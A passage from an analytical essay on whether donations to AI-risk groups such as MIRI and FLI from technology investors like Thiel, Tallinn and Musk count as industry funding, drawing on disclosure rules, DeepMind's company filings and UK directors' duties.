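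Medical journals deal with this through disclosure. In *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) separates the funding statement from the disclosure of interests. The funding statement names only those who directly supported the work. The disclosure of interests covers employment, consulting, patents, stock and anything else that might bias the work or appear to. The committee accepts that a relationship "does not always indicate a problematic influence" and leaves readers to judge. An author could therefore truthfully write "this work had no industry funding" in the funding statement and still have shares to declare.

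The ICMJE rules mainly concern authors, but one also concerns owners who fund research. If a funder has "a proprietary or financial interest in the outcome", editors may ask authors to sign a statement that they had full access to the data and take responsibility for the analysis. ICMJE doesn't limit this rule to companies, so it could apply to a founder who personally paid for a trial of his own company's drug.

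The disclosure form that journals introduced in 2009 also required authors to list associations going back 36 months with companies that might have an interest in the general area of the manuscript, according to *Uniform format for disclosure of competing interests in ICMJE journals*. Authors also had to list similar financial ties of spouses and children under 18. The stake test covers only what the donor held on the day of the gift. A donor who sold DeepMind shares to Google for cash in January 2014 and gave to AI-risk research a year later might have had no exposure left, but would still have had something to report under a 36-month rule. The longer window makes sense if the worry is that owning shares shapes how people think about a company, but a stake the donor has already sold is irrelevant if the worry is that the donor hoped to profit.

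### The tobacco convention

Tobacco control has the strictest official rules on indirect industry money. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention obliges governments to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests" of the tobacco industry, and the member states adopted guidelines for it in 2008. The convention defines the industry narrowly, as manufacturers, wholesale distributors and importers. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013) extend the protection to "organizations and individuals that work to further the interests of the tobacco industry", and warn that the industry uses front groups and individuals who act for it openly or covertly.

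How far this extends depends on who is involved. Government officials have to declare and give up any direct interest in the industry, which is a stake test with the threshold at zero. The guidelines say that a gift or research grant to an official can create a conflict even if nobody promised anything in return. Outsiders are covered if they work to further the industry's interests, but the guidelines don't say whether that means trying to help the industry or merely helping it. If it means trying, somebody has to show a purpose, and the rule is close to a mandate test. If it means helping, a sincere scientist with no link to any company could count as part of the tobacco industry because a finding happened to help the industry. Under either reading, a shareholder's private gift isn't automatically industry money.

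Under the WHO guidelines, tobacco companies also have to report their philanthropy, and governments should refuse contributions from them and from those who work for their interests. WHO justifies this by saying that the conflict between the industry and public health is "fundamental and irreconcilable", because the product is addictive and kills people. It would be hard to say the same of AI companies and AI-risk research between 2008 and 2015. A tobacco company loses customers whenever tobacco control succeeds, but an AI company could lose from a ban and gain from better methods of controlling its systems, and the same research group's work might lead to both. The guidelines also protect governments while they make policy. MIRI and FHI made no policy, though they may have hoped to influence it.

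### Foundations that own one company's shares

The closest precedents for a founder's gift are foundations whose money comes from a single company. US law treats their shareholdings mainly as a problem of control. Section 4943 of the tax code, enacted in 1969, generally limits a private foundation and its insiders, including its major donors and their families, to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people control the company. A foundation over the limit must sell the excess or pay a tax on it, and it normally has five years to sell shares it receives as a gift.

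The stake test could usefully borrow this rule's practice of adding the founder's own shares to the foundation's, so that a founder can't make a large holding look small by splitting it. But 20% of the votes is a poor threshold for financial interest. Someone with 1% of a $300 billion company has $3 billion at stake and is far below the limit. Separate rules restrict dealings between a foundation and its insiders, but the Treasury's regulations allow insiders a benefit that is only "incidental or tenuous". If a grantee's discovery raised the price of a founder's shares, that gain might well qualify.

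Even a very large holding may not matter, as Lilly Endowment shows. Members of the Lilly family set it up in 1937 with shares in their drug company, Eli Lilly, and it has held about a tenth of the company in recent years. It gives mainly to religion, education and community development. A grant to train preachers has no plausible effect on the company's drug sales, so the endowment has no exposure under the stake test when it makes one. The network test would still count the grant as drug-industry money.

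The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation is a harder case. Its founder ran Johnson & Johnson and left the foundation his shares. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* (Stuckler, Basu and McKee, 2011) reports that the company was still the foundation's main investment and that some people had sat on both boards. The foundation also helped lead efforts to get Americans to stop smoking, and Johnson & Johnson was a leading maker of products that help people quit.

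Under the payer test, the foundation's funding doesn't count as industry involvement, because the money came from its own endowment. The overlap between the boards is some reason to look for a mandate, but it isn't itself a mandate. Under the stake test, the campaign against smoking counts as funded by the drug industry. This result is awkward because a health foundation with no shares in Johnson & Johnson would have had good reason to fund the same campaign. Stuckler and colleagues themselves say the case may reflect aligned interests. The shares are still a reason to check certain choices, such as whether the foundation favoured treatment with nicotine products over cigarette taxes.

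The study covers five foundations: Gates, Ford, Kellogg, Robert Wood Johnson and Rockefeller. To "follow the money", Stuckler and colleagues asked where it came from, who decided how to spend it, and who benefited. They took shareholdings from tax returns and filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. They then looked for people who sat on the boards of both foundations and companies, and for companies that stood to gain from grants. All five foundations had investments in food and drug companies.

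Most of the detail concerns the Gates Foundation. It held more than 15 million Coca-Cola shares directly, which made up over 7% of its portfolio. About half of its stock was in Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, which owned 8.7% of Coca-Cola. Buffett was a trustee of the foundation and had been a Coca-Cola director until 2006. The foundation gave $7.5 million to a scheme that brought mango and passion fruit farmers into Coca-Cola's supply chain, and Coca-Cola and one of its bottlers put in $4 million. Under the foundation's conflict-of-interest policy, employees did not need to disclose holdings in Berkshire Hathaway or Microsoft.

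Stuckler and colleagues say they could see the ties but couldn't tell whether any of them had caused a decision. They note that critics had faulted the Gates Foundation for spending so little on chronic diseases such as diabetes, which sugary drinks may make more common. The same criticism covered the World Bank and national aid agencies, which together with the foundation gave these diseases less than 3% of their budgets. If governments that didn't depend on Coca-Cola dividends had much the same priorities as the foundation, its Coca-Cola shares probably don't explain its priorities. The fruit scheme is better evidence of a problem, because there the grant directly served a company in which the foundation had invested.

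The same method suits AI-risk funding because a few rich people supplied most of the large gifts, some of them also helped to run the organisations they funded, and company filings can sometimes show what they owned. The method's main limitation also applies here, since a list of shareholdings and board seats can't show why anybody gave.

The funding of AI-risk research also differs from the public health cases in important ways. A foundation built on one company's shares depends on that company for its income, whereas an AI investment may have been a tiny part of a technology founder's fortune. A US foundation's yearly tax return shows its larger investments as well as its grants, whereas private donors seldom have to disclose what they own. The link between grant and profit was also much easier to see in public health, because Johnson & Johnson already sold products to people who wanted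 to stop smoking and Coca-Cola already bought fruit. Anyone claiming that a MIRI paper on decision theory helped an AI start-up in 2012 would have to explain how, and the explanation would probably involve reputation, recruitment or regulation many years later.

### How studies of AI research count industry ties

Two recent attempts to measure industry money in AI research use definitions close to the payer test. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare Big Tech's support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They chose 14 companies through discussions and a vote that included people outside the project. The list includes Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple, as well as OpenAI. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants, awards and jobs from those companies.

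Abdalla and Abdalla could establish the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77, or 52%, had received money directly from a listed company. The other 118 had published too little to tell, so the share for the whole group could be from 29% to 73%. Among professors who had written at least one paper on the ethics or fairness of AI, 19 out of 33 had received such money. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted funding during graduate study and any past work for a listed company, including internships, the numbers rose to 125 out of 148 for all professors and 32 out of 33 for the ethics group. They also found that 10 of 17 position papers about AI and society in Nature and Science had at least one author with a tie of this kind.

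A measure that catches 32 out of 33 people has much the same problem as the network test. It shows how common the ties are, but it can't help anyone tell compromised work from independent work. Mohamed Abdalla, one of the two investigators, would also count, because he discloses an internship at Google. The investigators don't claim that the companies meant to influence anybody. In their view, money can distort research without that intention, and outsiders know what tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits forced them to release internal documents. For AI-risk gifts, too, the best evidence of a corporate mandate would be internal documents that a company has no reason to publish.

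They use a wider definition of industry funding in their argument than in their counts, which would miss a founder's private gift. They repeat a report that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. They present this as an example of Big Tech cultivating friendly academics. But Schmidt's foundation isn't one of the 14 companies, so they would record a professor whose only outside grant came from it as having no Big Tech funding.

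*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger sample, 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, and uses the funders that each paper acknowledged. One person looked up the names that appeared most often and classed a funder as industry if it was "neither public nor non-profit". For the thousands of rarer names, a program checked for a close match with a company already on the list. By this measure, industry funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas warn that these figures are probably too low, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder and companies also help with computing power, data and staff.

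Their rule was meant for organisations, and it gives odd results for a rich individual. Taken literally, a person is neither a public body nor a nonprofit, so a paper that named a founder as its funder would count as industry-funded, however the founder had made their money. If the same founder gave through a foundation, the paper would count as nonprofit-funded, even though the donor's interests were the same. The papers that came out of FLI's 2015 grants would also count as nonprofit-funded, since they would normally name FLI as the funder, not Musk.

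The name matching creates a similar problem for foundations named after companies. The VW Foundation, which helped pay for this study, is a nonprofit independent of the carmaker. Someone who looked it up would class it as non-industry, but a program with Volkswagen on its list of companies might count it as industry.

Researchers who worry about policy advice sometimes use a wider definition that includes founders. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises an article by 17 academics urging lawmakers to wait for strong evidence before regulating AI. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. Casper and colleagues count these ties because future AI rules might affect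 the companies, which is the reasoning behind the stake test. The same reasoning applies to a co-founder who pays for somebody else's policy article. However, they don't set a minimum stake, and AI regulation might affect a great many companies.

### Matching the test to the accusation

The right test for industry involvement depends on the complaint about the early money. Someone who says that AI companies planned and paid for the fear of extinction needs evidence of company payments or corporate mandates. Someone who says that the donors stood to get richer needs evidence of their financial exposure to AI. It is also reasonable to complain that a few wealthy technologists had too much say over which dangers researchers studied. That complaint requires only evidence of who the donors were, and it would be just as strong if none of them had ever owned a share in an AI company.

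Many bad arguments on the subject use evidence about one test to draw a conclusion about another, which doesn't follow even if the evidence is accurate. A critic points out that MIRI's donors were technology founders, which satisfies the network test, and then writes as though the AI industry had commissioned MIRI's research. A defender replies that no company paid, and concludes that nobody involved had a financial interest.

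For gifts from individuals, the stake test and the mandate test are the most useful pair because they can separate one technology founder from another. It is better to report their results separately than to combine them. A donor with a large holding and no mandate had a reason to care about the industry's fortunes but wasn't acting for a company, and a single label would hide one of those facts. The threshold for the stake test should be fixed before anyone looks up what the donors owned. Otherwise it is easy to choose $1 million or $100 million depending on whether one wants Tallinn or Musk to count.

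## What the donors owned when they gave

The stake test requires knowing what the donor's holdings in AI companies were worth on the day of each gift. DeepMind is the best place to start, because Thiel, Tallinn and Musk had all invested in it and British companies have to file lists of their shareholders. Suppose a donor counts as exposed if a rise of 10% or less in the value of those holdings would repay the gift. This threshold is arbitrary, but it favors the critics, since a small nonprofit would have to achieve a great deal to raise a company's value by 10%.

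### Reading DeepMind's filings

In these years a British private company had to file an annual return with Companies House, the UK company register. The return showed how many shares were in issue on one day of the year and who held them. DeepMind's day was 23 September, the anniversary of its incorporation in 2010. Companies reported any shares issued between returns on a separate form, with the date of issue. To find what a donor held on the day of a gift, one can take the last return before the gift, add any shares the donor bought between the two dates, and check the result against the next return.

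DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2011) lists 6,383,752 shares. Three funds belonging to Founders Fund, the venture capital firm Thiel co-founded, held 2,471,998 of them, or 38.7%. Investors in the Series A, DeepMind's first large funding round, paid £0.5714 a share, so the three funds' stake would have cost about £1.4 million at that price. The first accounts DeepMind filed record a loss of £293,373 and a bank balance of £1,851,470 at the end of September 2011.

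By the time of DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2012), the company had 10,582,346 shares, and the latest price was £3.5237, about six times the Series A price. Founders Fund still had all its Series A shares, but they made up only 23.4% of the company because DeepMind had issued more than four million new shares. Founders Fund's full stake may have been larger, since it bought about two million more shares at some point between the 2011 return and the sale to Google.

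Tallinn took no part in DeepMind's Series A. He has said that his investment fund joined the second and third rounds and came to own about 1% of the company. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* dates the first issue of new shares after the 2011 return to 28 December 2011, so he probably had no stake before then.

The figures for the sale come from DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2014), which was made up to September, eight months after Google bought the company. It can be used for this because a return also lists shares transferred since the previous one. It gives a total of 16,406,358 shares, of which Musk's trust had owned 505,051, or 3.1%. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, a news article based on the company's filings, puts Founders Fund at 4,490,487 shares, or 27.4%.

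Press reports have both overstated and understated these stakes. Pulse says that Thiel's Founders Fund owned more than all three founders, which is true of each founder individually but not of the three combined. Hassabis had 3,435,605 shares, Mustafa Suleyman 867,672 and Shane Legg 736,406, together 30.7% of the company. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* calls the fund a small investor, although it owned more of DeepMind than Hassabis did.

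The 2014 return dates the transfers to 17 March 2014, but DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) show that Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn resigned as directors on 24 January, and Google confirmed the purchase two days later. Companies normally register a transfer only after the buyer has dealt with stamp duty, which may explain the delay. The January date is probably the right one to use for a gift made in February 2014, because the sellers could no longer gain from a rise in DeepMind's value.

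The return also lists the legal owner of the shares, who isn't always the person with money at stake. Deakin Enterprises held 1,223,421 shares, or 7.5% of the company, and its name doesn't show whose money it was. A search for Tallinn's name alone could likewise miss the shares his fund held.

### Turning shares into money

Google didn't announce what it paid for DeepMind. Dawn's *Google buys artificial intelligence startup in UK* (2014) gives a reported price of $500 million, The Information gives more than $500 million, and Pulse gives $600 million. City A.M. gives £400 million, then worth about $660 million. Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind* lists reported prices from $400 million to $650 million.

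| Holder | Share of DeepMind | Value at $400m | Value at $600m | Value at $650m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 27.4% | $109m | $164m | $178m |
| Musk's trust | 3.1% | $12m | $18m | $20m |
| Tallinn's fund | about 1% | $4m | $6m | $6.5m |

These values are based on the assumption that Google paid the same amount for every share. It may not have, because DeepMind had more than one class of share, and Companies House lists a change to share rights in December 2013, a month before the sale.

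Thiel didn't receive the $164 million either. A venture capital fund invests mostly other people's money. CapEdge's *Founders Fund V Principals Fund LP* reports that a later fund from the same firm raised $1.02 billion from 109 investors. A fund's managers typically keep about a fifth of the profits, plus the return on their own investment. How much of the DeepMind money reached Thiel isn't public.

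Fund managers draw the same distinction in their own filings. In a 2014 disclosure of Facebook shares, reproduced by FinancialReports, a managing member of an earlier Founders Fund vehicle says he may share power over how the fund votes and invests its shares, but disclaims ownership beyond his own financial interest in them. Thiel's influence over a 27.4% stake could therefore have been much greater than his personal financial interest in it.

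### The rise that would repay a gift

A gift pays for itself if the donor's holdings rise by G/E, the gift divided by their value. In money, the rise for the company as a whole is

rise needed = gift ÷ donor's share of the company

Dividing the result by the value of the company gives G/E again, as a percentage.

Thiel's recorded support for MIRI was about $1.6 million. A donor who owned 27.4% of DeepMind would recover that amount if the company gained about $6 million in value, or 1% of its value at $600 million. If Thiel was entitled to half of Founders Fund's gains, DeepMind would have had to gain about $12 million, or 2%. If he was entitled to a fifth, it would have had to gain about $29 million, or 5%. The required gain stays under the 10% threshold unless his share of the fund's gains was less than about a tenth.

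Tallinn's position was very different. A donor with 1% of DeepMind who gives $1 million needs the company to gain $100 million, or 17% of its value. Doubts about the sale price affect the percentages but not the dollar figures, which depend only on the size of the gift and the donor's share. Tallinn's percentage would be 25% at $400 million and 15% at $650 million, so he is over the threshold at any of the reported prices.

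Both examples use more money than the donors gave while they held the shares. Thiel's $1.6 million probably includes gifts from before DeepMind existed, and the roughly $1 million that MIRI credits to Tallinn includes later gifts. Testing each cheque separately would also be wrong, because a gift of $100,000 needs only a tenth of the rise that a gift of $1 million needs, but also pays for only a tenth of the work. The fairest total is everything the donor gave while holding the shares. For Tallinn, the only recorded amount that clearly falls mostly within that period is the $100,000 he gave MIRI in 2013–14. That amount needs a rise of $10 million, or 1.7% of the sale price, which puts him well under the threshold.

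However, the sale price is also the wrong value for most of the gifts, since the test depends on what the shares were worth on the day of the gift. The table shows how much the date matters for a gift of $175,000, roughly what Thiel gave MIRI in an average year. It uses a rate of $1.60 to the pound and counts all of Founders Fund's stake as the donor's.

| Date | Value of DeepMind | Founders Fund's share | Rise needed to repay $175,000 |
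|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | about $6m | 38.7% | 8% |
| September 2012 | about $60m | at least 23.4% | at most 1.3% |
| January 2014 | $600m | 27.4% | 0.1% |

The first two values come from multiplying the total number of shares by the latest price. This probably overstates the company's value, because new investors often get better rights than holders of ordinary shares. If Thiel was entitled to only a fifth of the fund's gains, the percentages would be five times as high. The same yearly gift would then have required a rise of nearly 40% in 2011, but at most about 6% a year later.

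DeepMind's accounts also allow a rough estimate of its value in 2013. Its share premium, the amount investors had paid above the face value of their shares, rose from £16.7 million at the end of 2012 to £41.4 million at the end of 2013. The company issued about 5.8 million shares between September 2012 and the sale. Even if it issued all of them in 2013, investors paid an average of at least £4.24 a share, which suggests a company worth about £70 million, or $110 million. Tallinn's 1% would have been worth about $1.1 million at that price. His stake would then have had to rise by 9% to cover his $100,000, just under the threshold, instead of the 1.7% that the sale price suggests.

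Neither figure is clearly the right one for the last months of 2013. Pulse mentions a report that Facebook had also been interested in DeepMind before Google bought it. A shareholder who knew that two large companies wanted the business would have expected much more than the price in the last round. Companies House holds the return made up to 23 September 2013, with a full list of shareholders. It is the best record of who owned what at that stage, but it can't show what the owners expected to get.

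These calculations show whether a financial motive was possible, not whether anyone acted on one. Even a gift that a 1% rise in the value of the donor's stake would have repaid may have done nothing for the company, or harmed it, because MIRI was warning people that the kind of machine DeepMind hoped to build might kill them. A high required rise is stronger evidence against a profit motive, though some donors overestimate what their money can do.

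The figures also leave out what else a donor could have done with the money. Founders Fund's first 38.7% of DeepMind cost about £1.4 million, or $2.3 million, not far from the $1.6 million that MIRI credits to Thiel's foundation. At the reported sale price, those first shares were worth about $90 million. Nobody could have known that in 2011, and an investor can't always buy as many shares as he wants. Still, buying shares was a much more direct way to try to profit from DeepMind than paying for research at MIRI.

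### Gifts before, during and after ownership

For several of the best-known gifts, the dates settle the matter of DeepMind without any arithmetic.

| Gift | DeepMind shares at the time | Other holdings to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel to MIRI, winter 2005–06 | none, since the company did not exist | Facebook |
| Tallinn and Edwin Evans to MIRI, December 2010 to January 2011 | none for Tallinn | not known |
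| Thiel to MIRI, March 2013 to February 2014 | through Founders Fund, until January 2014 | Facebook, Palantir |
| Tallinn to MIRI, March 2013 to February 2014 | about 1%, until January 2014 | not known |
| Tallinn, Evans and Richard Schwall to MIRI, summer 2014 | none for Tallinn | Vicarious |
| Musk to FLI, January 2015 | none | Vicarious, Tesla |
| Open Philanthropy to FLI, 2015 | none known | Vicarious, Facebook |

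Thiel was supporting MIRI more than four years before DeepMind existed, so he can't have started in order to protect his shares in it. He could have continued for that reason, so his early start is weak evidence about why he gave in 2013. MIRI's figure of $250,000 for his support covers the twelve months to the end of February 2014, and Founders Fund no longer owned its DeepMind shares in the last five weeks of that period. Thiel may have given some of the money in those weeks, or all of it earlier.

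Tallinn also began giving before he invested. He was matching donations to MIRI at the end of 2010, about a year before his fund could first have bought into DeepMind's second round. He had a financial stake in DeepMind for about two years in the middle of the period, until Google bought the company.

Musk gave FLI $10 million a year after his trust had sold its DeepMind shares, so those shares could not have been his motive unless Google paid him in its own stock and he kept it. Even then, financial gain would not explain the gift, because his stake was worth about $18 million and would have had to rise by more than half to repay $10 million.

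### Vicarious, Tesla and Facebook

None of the donors in the table had any known financial exposure to DeepMind after January 2014, but several soon bought shares in another company with a similar aim. In March 2014 Vicarious, a San Francisco start-up that wanted to build a machine able to think like a person, raised $40 million. StrictlyVC, a newsletter about venture capital, lists fifteen investors in the round, including Musk, Altman, Founders Fund, Good Ventures and Metaplanet Holdings. Metaplanet was Tallinn's investment company, according to Nordic9's *Metaplanet Holdings*.

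The newsletter doesn't say how much each of them invested, but all fifteen investors together put in $40 million. Musk would have needed at least $100 million of Vicarious shares for a 10% rise to repay his gift to FLI. Unless he already had a large stake or the company's value rose very quickly in the ten months after the round, his shares can't have been worth that much.

A stake in Vicarious could have put the donors of the smaller gifts under the threshold. Tallinn and two others offered MIRI up to $200,000 in the summer of 2014. Even if Tallinn had paid the whole amount, $2 million of Vicarious shares would have been enough. Open Philanthropy's $1.2 million for FLI came from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, had invested in Vicarious. They would have needed $12 million of shares. Both amounts are possible in a round of $40 million, though $12 million would be a lot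 for one investor out of fifteen. Any profit on the shares would have belonged to Good Ventures, so the couple could have used it for more grants but couldn't have spent it on themselves.

In January 2015 Tesla was worth roughly $25 billion, and Musk owned more than a fifth of it. A rise of about $50 million, or 0.2%, in Tesla's value would have added enough to his stake to cover the $10 million he gave to FLI. On these numbers, he had far more money at stake in Tesla than Thiel or Tallinn ever had in DeepMind.

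But it is hard to see how FLI's research grants could have raised Tesla's value by $50 million. Almost all of DeepMind's value depended on AI, while Tesla sold electric cars. In late 2014 Tesla started fitting them with cameras and radar for driver assistance, and research on making such systems reliable might have helped it eventually. If investors attributed 1% of Tesla's value to this technology, that part of the business was worth $250 million, and the grants would have had to raise its value by 20%, which is over the threshold. If investors attributed 10%, the grants would have had to raise it by only 2%. The result for Musk depends almost entirely on this percentage, which nobody can look up.

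Moskovitz's and Thiel's Facebook shares raise the same difficulty. Moskovitz still had billions of dollars in Facebook shares in 2015, so a rise of less than 0.1% in their price would have covered Open Philanthropy's grant to FLI. Thiel invested in Facebook in 2004, according to a biography from SMU, a university in Texas, and he owned shares throughout the years when he was giving to MIRI. He sold most of them in 2012, after the company went public, so his exposure to Facebook fell sharply just as DeepMind was becoming valuable.

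Facebook was a website for students in 2006, so Thiel's stake in it did not make his gift that year AI money. The case for counting Facebook money as AI money was stronger by 2015. The company had opened an AI research laboratory at the end of 2013 and, if the report in Pulse is right, had tried to buy DeepMind. But nearly all its income still came from advertising, and better research on controlling advanced AI would have made little difference to that income in the short run.

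### Which companies to count

Official categories don't help much in identifying AI companies. DeepMind filed its returns under the industry code for research and development in the natural sciences and engineering, which would also fit a company working on batteries. Any list of AI companies between 2008 and 2015 therefore depends on judgement, and the choice of companies changes the results more than any doubt about DeepMind's price.

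The narrowest sensible list includes only companies that said they were trying to build general AI, which at the time meant DeepMind, Vicarious and few others. This list fits the accusation best, because MIRI and FHI were writing about machines that could match or exceed people at most tasks, and a company trying to build one had the most to gain or lose from what they wrote. By this measure, Thiel and Tallinn would have had exposure for part of the period and Musk very little.

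A wider list adds large companies with serious AI laboratories, such as Google, Microsoft and, from the end of 2013, Facebook. Rules on AI could have affected these companies, which employed many of the researchers FLI hoped to reach. Their owners had a stake in AI, but it was usually much smaller than their stake in search, software or advertising.

The widest list includes every company that used machine learning in a product. By 2015, that includes Tesla and Palantir, a data analysis company that Thiel co-founded in 2004. It also includes most large banks and retailers, which used similar methods to detect fraud or recommend products. By this standard, almost every rich donor to any cause owned part of the AI industry, so the stake test doesn't distinguish Musk from someone who made a fortune in supermarkets.

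The list is best limited to companies that the funded work could have helped or harmed. A 2011 grant for theoretical work on superhuman machines had a plausible connection with DeepMind and hardly any with Palantir. FLI's 2015 programme paid for work on the reliability of AI in general, so there is more reason to consider Tesla and Google. The list can therefore grow over the period, but each addition needs an explanation of how the grant could have affected the company, based on what the company was doing when the donor gave. That many people would now call Palantir an AI company has no bearing on what a donor stood to gain from MIRI's work in 2011.

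## Whether a company stood behind the gift

A donor's shareholdings show what the donor could have gained, but only evidence of a corporate mandate can show whether a company asked for the gift.

### What a mandate would leave behind

A company that funds research usually creates records. Somebody approves the money and puts it in a budget. If the subject is sensitive, the board may discuss it and record its decision in the minutes. An employee, often in public affairs, deals with the recipient, who may have to send reports. The agreement may include terms that help the company, such as publicity or a say in the choice of topics.

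Outsiders can see very little of this. DeepMind's filings at Companies House from 2012 to early 2014 consist of accounts, share issues, resolutions, changes of director and similar items. They don't include board minutes, which UK companies don't have to file. Companies only have to keep minutes for ten years, so DeepMind may no longer have those of any meeting Tallinn attended. For 2013 DeepMind filed abbreviated accounts, which let small companies leave out their profit and loss account, so any donation it made to MIRI that year would probably not appear in them.

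The posts that donors held are much easier to establish, and they suggest where to look for a mandate.

| Gift | Donor's company post at the time | Records that could show a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel to MIRI | partner in Founders Fund, which had a seat on DeepMind's board from 2011 | grant agreements, the fund's letters to its investors |
| Tallinn to MIRI and CSER | director of DeepMind from December 2011 to January 2014 | DeepMind's minutes and emails |
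| Musk to FLI | chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | the gift agreement, Tesla's minutes |
| Eric and Mary Horvitz to Stanford | Eric was a senior researcher at Microsoft | the gift agreement, Microsoft's budgets |

Nearly all the documents in the last column are private, so the lack of a known mandate for these gifts is weaker evidence than it would be if someone had read the agreements and found none.

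### Tallinn's seat on DeepMind's board

Tallinn is the hardest case because he gave to AI-risk groups, and helped to found one, while he was a director of an AI company. Companies House lists him as a director from 23 December 2011 to 24 January 2014 and gives his occupation as investor. The Future of Life Institute's profile, *Jaan Tallinn*, calls him a "former investor director", which normally means someone who joined a board because of an investment.

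UK company directors have legal duties that could look like a mandate. Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to act in the way he considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. He must also consider matters such as long-term consequences, employees, the community and the company's reputation. According to the government's notes to the Act, the director's good-faith judgment determines what counts as success. A director could therefore decide that DeepMind would do better in the long run if it took safety seriously, and vote accordingly at board meetings.

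A critic could also argue that Tallinn may have given to MIRI and CSER under his duty to promote DeepMind's success, because both worked on a subject that mattered to DeepMind. Section 172 doesn't expressly limit that duty to what a director does at work.

If a director's duty to the company covered private gifts, it would also cover everything else he did with his own time and money. He would have to choose a church or a political party to suit the company, and every donation by every company director would count as corporate money. Tallinn would also have had to stop supporting MIRI if he thought its warnings would hurt DeepMind.

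English judges have described directors' duties more narrowly. *Director's Fiduciary Duty not to divert a 'Maturing business Opportunity'* (Hill, 2024), a barrister's note, quotes a 2018 High Court judgment on fiduciaries, people whom the law requires to be loyal to someone else. Mrs Justice Cockerill explained that a person can be a fiduciary in one part of his activities and not in others, depending on whether he has undertaken to act for someone else "in a particular matter". She also noted that a director's duties don't bind him when he acts as a shareholder.

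Neither point was about charity, and Hill cites no case about a director's private gifts. Still, if a director may vote his own shares without regard to those duties, it would be odd if he had to spend his own money for the company's benefit.

The Supreme Court's latest ruling on section 172, *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Francesco Costa* (Lord Briggs, 2026), also concerns how directors run a company. The company had agreed to work towards a sale by the end of 2019, and the board left its chairman, Costa, in charge of it. Costa thought a later sale would bring more money, so he delayed it and misled the other directors. The pandemic then ruined the prospect of a good sale. The trial judge found no breach of section 172 because Costa sincerely believed he was helping. The Supreme Court found a breach because a director's conduct, as well as his beliefs, must be in good faith.

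Briggs based this largely on the board's right to manage the company collectively. By the same reasoning, a plan for DeepMind to promote itself through AI-risk charities would have been a matter for its board, and Tallinn couldn't properly have made it company policy on his own. But the lack of a board minute doesn't prove that DeepMind's directors had no part in his giving. The other directors in Briggs's case left Costa to run the sale, and Briggs inferred that they had delegated it to him. DeepMind's directors could have encouraged Tallinn's giving just as informally.

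Section 175 of the Act does affect what directors do outside the company. They must avoid situations in which their interests conflict, or might conflict, with the company's, including conflicts between duties to two organisations. Tallinn helped start a centre that studied the dangers of AI while he was a director of a company trying to build it. If that created a real possibility of conflict, he needed the other directors' permission, given without relying on his vote. According to the official notes, *General Duties of Directors*, boards of private companies can authorise such conflicts by default.

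A record of that permission would show that DeepMind's directors knew about his philanthropy and tolerated it, but not that they had asked for it. The legal concern under section 175 is that a director's outside commitments might harm the company, which is nearly the opposite of what critics suspect.

The dates are also evidence against a mandate. Tallinn began supporting MIRI before he joined DeepMind's board and continued after he left. CSER is less clear, because he helped found it in 2012, while he was on the board. But Huw Price, a co-founder, traced his own interest to a taxi ride with Tallinn in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011, when Tallinn told him how likely he thought he was to die because of AI. That was before Tallinn became a director that December.

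### Nosek's seat and Thiel's influence

Luke Nosek, who co-founded PayPal and Founders Fund with Thiel, was a director of DeepMind from February 2011 until the sale to Google. A DeepMind spokesperson told Pulse that Nosek represented Founders Fund on the board and that "the founders always held a board majority".

A simple count of directors on the register doesn't support the second claim. Companies House lists three directors from February to December 2011, and only Hassabis was a founder. Legg and Suleyman joined on the same day as Tallinn, which gave the founders three seats out of five. Bart Swanson became a sixth director in June 2013, so the founders had half the seats for the last seven months. The spokesperson may have been thinking of votes, since a company's articles can give some directors extra votes or the chair a casting vote. The articles in force at the time should show whether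 this company's did.

Whatever the exact majority, Nosek and Tallinn had at most one seat each. In the first ten months, before Tallinn joined, Nosek and the other director, David Gammon, could have outvoted Hassabis by headcount. From December 2011, the two investors would have needed a founder's support to commit DeepMind to anything, at least until Swanson arrived.

Nosek's seat also didn't make Thiel a director. A director nominated by an investor still owes his duties to the company and must use his own judgment under section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006*. The Act extends directors' duties as far as possible to a "shadow director", someone outside the board whose instructions the directors usually follow. There is some evidence that Thiel wasn't one. According to Pulse, Hassabis said that Thiel had wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley but the founders persuaded him otherwise.

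If Thiel had controlled DeepMind, he could have given the company orders, but a mandate would require DeepMind to have had some authority over him. Founders Fund is a more plausible source of a mandate, because he helped to manage other people's money there and could have supported MIRI to protect their investment. But MIRI credits the gifts to Thiel and his foundation, and he was giving before DeepMind existed. A letter to the fund's investors about how MIRI's work would help their DeepMind shares would be good evidence that his reasons had changed.

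### Horvitz, Amlin and OpenAI's corporate backers

Amlin's support for FHI is a useful comparison because nobody disputes that it was corporate. Amlin had a sound business reason to pay philosophers at Oxford, since the programme dealt with flaws in insurers' risk models that could cost the company a great deal of money. FHI researchers worked on it with people from the insurance business, and Amlin let FHI put the company's name on the programme.

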